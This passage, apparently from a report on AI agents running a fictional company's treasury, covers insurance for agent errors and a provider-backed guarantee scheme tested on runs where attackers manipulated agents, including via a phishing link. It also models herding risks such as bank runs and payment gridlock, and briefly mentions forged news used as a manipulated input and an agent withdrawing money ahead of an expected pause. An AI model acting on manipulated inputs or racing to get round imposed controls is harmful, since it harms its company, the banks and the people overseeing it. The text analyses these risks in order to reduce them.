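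Ordinary insurance may fill some of the gap. Crime policies can cover theft by employees and fraudulent transfers, but they are usually written for cases in which a person was dishonest or deceived, and a misread date involves no crime. Even when employees were deceived, American courts have disagreed about coverage. In *Medidata v Federal Insurance* (2018), an appeals court held that a computer-fraud policy covered money staff had sent after receiving spoofed emails. In *Apache v Great American* (2016), another court held that a similar policy didn't cover payments to a fraudster's account, because the email was only one step towards them. Directors' liability insurance typically pays for the directors' defence but not the company's missed interest. Some insurers have also begun to exclude losses caused by AI. Brackwell should ask its insurer for written answers on each of the four events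 in this section.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Hua and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, propose that the agent's provider put up a reserve in advance to back a promise about what the agent will do. The provider writes the promise in code, for example that the agent will pay only accounts on an approved list, and deposits the reserve with a program on a blockchain. The provider can't change the promise afterwards. While the agent works, the software logs its actions and sends the customer signed fingerprints of the log. A customer who finds a broken promise files a claim with a small deposit, and the provider has three days to give the log to an independent verifier. If the log shows a violation, is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, the customer receives a fixed sum from the reserve. If the claim fails, the provider keeps the customer's deposit.

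In tests on three sets of tasks, the system found a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. That share rose to 79.8% when the agents' software recorded permissions and other relevant facts in a structured form. The system raised false alarms in 6.7% of clean runs with the original software and 7.4% with the new version.

These averages probably overstate how well the system would work in new situations. In 427 of the 709 runs, an attacker had manipulated the agent, and the researchers could write promises against known attacks, such as one that banned a specific phishing link. The system caught 93% of those runs. In the other 282 runs, which involved customer service and office work, it caught 18% with the original software and 59% with the new version.

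For Brackwell, such a promise could cover a payment to an account that isn't on the list. It wouldn't cover a misread loan agreement, because the verifier checks only rules that code can test. It also wouldn't cover a payment to a fraudster if staff had been fooled by a forged change of bank details and added the account to the list. The fixed payout may differ greatly from the actual loss, and customers can collect it even if they provoked the violation themselves.

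Despite its name, the scheme works more like a performance bond than insurance, because the provider pays from its own deposit instead of sharing the risk with others. If one faulty update broke a £250,000 promise to each of 100 customers on the same night, the reserve would need £25m. The scheme funds claims in the order customers file them, so if the reserve ran out, the remaining customers would be paid only if the provider added more money. Hua and colleagues haven't worked out what promises should cost or how large reserves should be.

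### One name for each decision

Since Brackwell will bear most of these losses, it needs to know who in the company is responsible for preventing them. One person should answer for each decision, even when two have to approve it. The financial controller in the table runs the company's accounts.

| Decision | Accountable person | What that person controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's written mandate | Finance chief | Can lower any limit or withdraw the agent |
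| The forecast and the cash buffer | Treasurer | Can override the forecast and raise the buffer |
| Transfers within the group | Treasurer | Proposes the permitted accounts, releases large transfers and can reverse small ones |
| New or changed payees | Financial controller | Can refuse a change, and has no power to release payments |
| The supplier payment file | Payments manager | Can hold any payment until the evidence arrives |
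| Drawing on the revolver | Treasurer | Tests the covenant and releases the request |
| Loan terms | Finance chief | Sets the walk-away point and can end the talks |
| The compliance certificate | Finance chief | Agrees the definitions with the lawyer and can delay signing |
| The payment-practices report | The director who approves it | Can have the figures rebuilt from the original invoices |
| Software updates | Head of IT | Can block an update until the agent passes its tests |
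| Stopping the agent | The person on duty | Can cut off its access without asking anyone |

Naming someone in the table doesn't change who bears the loss in law. The lenders will still claim from Brackwell, and the second director who signs the certificate still answers for his own signature. English law has allowed an employer to recover its loss from a careless employee since *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), but employers rarely do. Brackwell should promise staff in writing that it won't claim against them for honest mistakes, because staff who fear a claim will hide their mistakes.

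A serious objection to such a table is that it provides scapegoats. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The payments manager could easily become one. If she has only a few seconds for each request, her name on a bad payment doesn't show that she could have caught the problem. Even reviewers with more time miss errors, as the coding experiment showed.

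The objection is right about people who lack the information, time or power to prevent a loss, but it is weaker for those who had all three. After TSB, a British bank, botched a computer migration in 2018, a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the main supplier. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready when he could have demanded better evidence. The rules he broke apply to senior managers at banks, not manufacturers, but "reasonable steps" is a fair standard for Brackwell too. It judges people by the checks they made, so a manager who compared a payment with the order and the delivery record isn't to blame for missing an excellent forgery.

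The same standard helps when no person is making the decision at the time. If the agent moves £1m at 3am while the treasurer is asleep, she can't answer for the transfer as if she had sent it, but she can answer for proposing that account and for reviewing the transfer the next morning. The head of IT answers for an update only if the vendor has to announce it and he can refuse it. If the payments manager asks for more time or another member of staff and doesn't get it, the finance chief's name should replace hers in the table.

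## When many companies' agents react alike

If a thousand companies' agents read the same bad news about a bank and all move their money out at once, the withdrawals may cause the bank to fail, even if each agent's decision was reasonable. Brackwell can name someone to answer for its own agent's bad decisions, but nobody there can answer for this combined harm.

The same thing can happen when companies all draw on their revolvers or all delay their payments. Central bankers have warned that agents could act alike, but no one appears to have documented a case, which isn't surprising when so few finance teams let agents manage cash. The evidence comes from simulations and from episodes in which people did the same things.

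### Leaving a bank

Suppose Brackwell's £5m sits in a bank with £10bn of deposits, half of them from 1,000 companies with £5m each. The bank can pay out £1.5bn today. The rest of the money is in loans and in bonds that it can sell quickly only at a loss.

One morning the bank's share price drops. Brackwell's agent estimates a 1% chance that the bank will fail and a likely loss of 20% of the balance if it does. Most of the balance is above the deposit insurance limit.

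Expected loss from staying = £5m × 1% × 20% = £10,000

Moving the money costs perhaps £500, so the agent recommends moving it. But the other companies' agents can make the same calculation, and once 300 of them have left, the £1.5bn is gone. The bank then has to sell bonds at a loss, which makes failure far more likely than 1%. An agent that predicts this has an even stronger reason to leave early. If it thinks a run would raise the chance of failure to 50%, staying through one has an expected cost of £500,000, even if the bank was sound before the run.

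In the November 2026 speech that dealt with customers' consent, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr also described how bank customers' agents could react alike. Until now customers have had to order each transfer, but an agent could move the money as soon as it spotted a better interest rate or a sign of instability. If many customers used similar agents, Infobae reports, he thought runs could unfold in minutes, faster than banks manage their liquidity or regulators can step in. CNA makes clear that he was again talking about retail customers, so applying this to company treasuries is an extrapolation. CNA also reports that 87% of the contacts in a Federal Reserve survey named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, but the worries listed are cyberattacks, complex financing and a slump in AI earnings, so the figure doesn't support Barr's scenario.

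The extrapolation is reasonable, though, because the fastest large bank run so far was mostly a run by companies. Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors, and about 94% of its deposits were above the insurance limit. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8bn loss on bonds and a plan to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's review, which Barr led, customers withdrew more than $40bn the next day, about a quarter of all deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw over $100bn more on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. By comparison, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, lost $19bn in deposits over 16 days.

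BTC-ECHO attributes much of the speed to smartphone banking and social media. The customers also knew one another and shared advisers, so they heard the same warnings at the same time. Similar agents could lead companies without such ties to react simultaneously too.

### Drawing on the revolver

Brackwell has £20m undrawn on its revolver. If a recession looks likely, its agent may suggest drawing all of it now, in case the lenders become stricter later. If the £20m costs 3 percentage points more in interest than it earns on deposit, drawing it costs a net £50,000 a month, which is cheap insurance for a company that might otherwise miss its payroll. The covenant wouldn't prevent this as long as the cash stays unspent.

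A bank promises to lend much more through credit lines than it expects companies to draw at once. International liquidity rules assume that companies will draw 10% of their ordinary unused credit lines in 30 days of stress, which is £3bn for a bank with £30bn of these lines. If agents at companies holding 40% of the total all drew their lines in full in the same week, the bank would have to find £12bn. It would probably cut back on new lending, and companies without a revolver would then face the shortage that the others had feared.

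In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, many companies drew on their existing credit lines at once, without AI agents. Ford alone drew $15.4bn. Business loans at American banks grew by about $480bn, or about a fifth, in the three weeks to 1 April, mostly because of these drawdowns.

The banks coped because they had strong capital, money from the Federal Reserve and a large inflow of deposits, according to Li, Strahan and Zhang's *Banks as Lenders of First Resort* (2020). Much of the borrowed cash stayed in the banking system, because companies drew it as a precaution and left it in an account. They will do this only while they trust the banks. If the fear is about one particular bank, its borrowers will draw their revolvers and send the cash elsewhere, so the bank's lending will rise while it loses deposits.

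### Waiting to be paid first

Payment gridlock can happen even when nobody doubts any bank. Suppose Brackwell owes a steel supplier £2m, the supplier owes a haulage company £2m, and the haulage company owes Brackwell £2m for trailers. Each could pay from its reserves, but their agents have all read the same gloomy forecast, and each holds its cash until its own customer pays. £6m stays unpaid, although the three debts cancel out. If any of the three paid, the others could pay within minutes.

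Late payments also cause more late payments. When customers pay late, a good forecasting agent lowers its forecast, which gives it a reason to pay its own suppliers later. Suppose every company in the circle passes on part of the delay it suffers and adds some of its own.

Final delay = days each company adds ÷ (1 − share it passes on)

If each company's agent adds three days of its own and passes on half the delay in its receipts, everyone ends up paying six days late. If the agents pass on 80%, everyone pays 15 days late, and if they pass on all of it, the delay never stops growing. Brackwell receives about £0.95m per working day. If it kept paying its own bills on time, a six-day delay in all its receipts would leave it about £5.7m short, which its cash and overdraft could just cover. A 15-day delay would leave it about £14m short, and it would have to draw on the revolver along with everyone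 else.

Banks face the same choice with payments to each other. In the experiment by Aldasoro and Desai, the model held back two small payments in every run in case an urgent one came up. That is cautious for one bank, but if every bank held back its payments, none would receive any. The experiment had only one decision-maker, so it couldn't show this. Work on several agents at once has begun, and the programme of a June 2026 Deutsche Bundesbank conference includes a talk by Desai on strategic interactions of AI agents in payment systems (Deutsche Bundesbank, 2026).

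PYMNTS applies the gridlock argument to corporate treasuries. It warns that thousands of agents could delay or speed up payments in response to the same signal, but doesn't report a case of this happening.

### Why similar models matter

Suppose each of the 1,000 companies' agents has a 2% chance of mistaking harmless news for a sign that the bank is failing. On average, 20 companies will leave the bank, whatever models their agents use. If agents on the same model always react alike and different models make their mistakes independently, the chance of the bank losing 300 companies at once depends heavily on how many different models the agents use.

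| Different models in use | Companies on each | Chance that at least 300 leave together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 3 | about 333 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 1 | practically zero |

Three models are worse than one here, because any of the three can start a run big enough to exhaust the bank's cash. A market split between a few big suppliers therefore isn't much protection. Real agents on the same model would react less uniformly than this, since they have different instructions and data and can answer the same question differently each time. But the table covers only mistakes. If the bank really is in trouble, good agents will all leave the bank, whichever models they run on.

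The Bundesbank's September 2026 article mentions herd behaviour by similar agents in one sentence, among several things that could amplify operational and systemic risks. It also describes the technology behind agentic payments as concentrating on a few protocols, interfaces and platforms. Barr made a related point about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He added that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could disrupt markets more widely, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). For a treasury, the manipulated input might be a forged news report that a bank has stopped paying out.

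### Do language models herd?

Strictly, herding means copying what others do. Agents can also act alike without observing each other, because they reason similarly from the same facts. Most experiments concern trading, and their results give less cause for concern about copying than about shared reasoning.

In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), models that traded in experimental markets didn't produce the large bubbles that people do. Their strategies varied less than people's and relied more on what the asset was worth. Less variation means that more agents reach the same conclusion at the same time. In a bank run, withdrawing money can be the correct decision for each company, but the combined withdrawals can ruin the bank.

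How agents react also depends on the kind of AI. In simulations of investors deciding whether to pull out of a fund, language models differed in what they expected others to do, so they coordinated less well and were harder to predict. Simpler programs that learn by trial and error withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. If these results carry over to treasuries, a mixture of language models would be less likely to empty a bank than the table suggests, but a regulator would struggle to predict their behavior.

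According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank told Parliament's Treasury Committee in April that it was running scenarios and simulations of AI risks, with herding as a focus, and rejected the committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. In *Agents of change*, a June speech at the European Central Bank's Sintra forum, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden (2026), warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers. She was speaking of financial markets, and said that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

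Breeden pointed to joint experiments with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on which features of an agent's design cause herding. These experiments, the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), use language-model agents as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The BIS plans to compare them with agents that follow fixed rules, and to test what happens under stress and which interventions help. The project was still under way in June. Its results should be better evidence on shared reactions than the trading experiments, but portfolio managers don't have to pay wages or draw on a revolving credit line, as a corporate treasury does.

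### Reasons to expect less trouble

Companies differ from one another more than investors in the same market do. Brackwell's main account is overdrawn, so it has nothing there to withdraw. A company with £50m in the same bank has much more to lose, but its loan agreement may require it to keep its accounts there. Some companies would break a covenant if they drew on their revolving credit facilities, and others have no such facility. Agents that read these contracts properly should reach different decisions from the same news.

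Large depositors already react quickly without agents. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew a quarter of its deposits in a day, with people making every decision. Agents could have shortened that to an hour, but the bank would have failed either way. Agents would make more difference at a bank whose customers are slow to act, because that delay has often given troubled banks time to find a buyer or a loan.

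The strongest reason is that limits slow agents down. Under the mandate set out earlier, Brackwell's agent can't send money to a new bank or draw on the revolver, and it can move only £1m a day within the group. If most companies adopted similar limits, agents alone couldn't cause a run.

Limits on what agents may do have two weaknesses. An agent that may move only £1m a day has a reason to start at the first faint sign of trouble, because it needs five days to empty a £5m account. An agent that may only recommend withdrawals can still lead many people to act at once. If a thousand treasurers receive the same recommendation at 8am and each approves it in nine seconds, the bank loses its deposits almost as fast as if the agents had moved the money themselves.

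### What one treasurer can do

Brackwell's £5m is 0.1% of the companies' deposits in the example, so leaving it there won't save the bank. The treasurer's duty is to Brackwell in any case. She is likely to keep up only the precautions that also protect the company if its own agent overreacts.

She can prepare before there is any alarm. If she splits the £5m evenly between two banks, the failure of either one puts only half of it at risk, so she has less reason to join a run. She also needs to open and test the second account in advance, because banks can take weeks to open one.

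Routine transfers are easy to stagger. The agent can pick a random time in the afternoon instead of acting the moment a market signal changes, or repay an overdraft over a few days at little cost. Staggering withdrawals from a bank that is actually failing is riskier, because the company may never get the last part of its money out.

A person should therefore decide whether to leave a bank. The agent can prepare the transfer and set out the evidence, including whether its sources are independent or all repeat one report. The treasurer can then call the bank, check what the loan agreement requires and ask whether Brackwell would lose its revolving credit line by leaving. She or her deputy must be able to do this within about an hour, even on weekends, because a bank can fail as quickly as Silicon Valley Bank, which lasted less than two days after its announcement.

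She can set a trigger for the revolver based on Brackwell's own forecast, such as cash falling below the planned buffer within three weeks, and tell the agent not to treat other companies' drawings as a reason to draw. The agent shouldn't postpone a supplier payment that is due without her approval. Paying £1m on time instead of six days late costs about £1,300 in overdraft interest.

### What only banks and authorities can do

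No treasurer can see how many other companies use the same model. A bank can see how many of its own customers do if their agents log in under their own identities, and a regulator could combine the banks' figures. Banks could pay more for deposits that require a month's notice before withdrawal, or hold more cash against balances that agents control. The liquidity rules assume that companies withdraw 40% of their ordinary uninsured deposits over 30 days. Silicon Valley Bank lost a quarter of its deposits in one day, so regulators may need to test shorter periods.

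Central banks can lend to a sound bank that has run out of cash, as long as the loan arrives before the bank has to close. Over the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the American authorities protected all its depositors and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds. When payments between banks gridlock, the operator of the payment system can match payments that offset each other and settle them together, as the Bank of England's system does. Brackwell, the steel supplier and the haulier have no such operator unless they set one up themselves.

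Breeden also raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty models caused a collapse. These guardrails may work less well where trading is private or fragmented, according to a contribution to the same forum published by the ECB (2026). Deposits and revolvers are private contracts, so no exchange can halt them. An authority could order a pause in withdrawals, but an agent that expected the pause would try to withdraw its company's money first.
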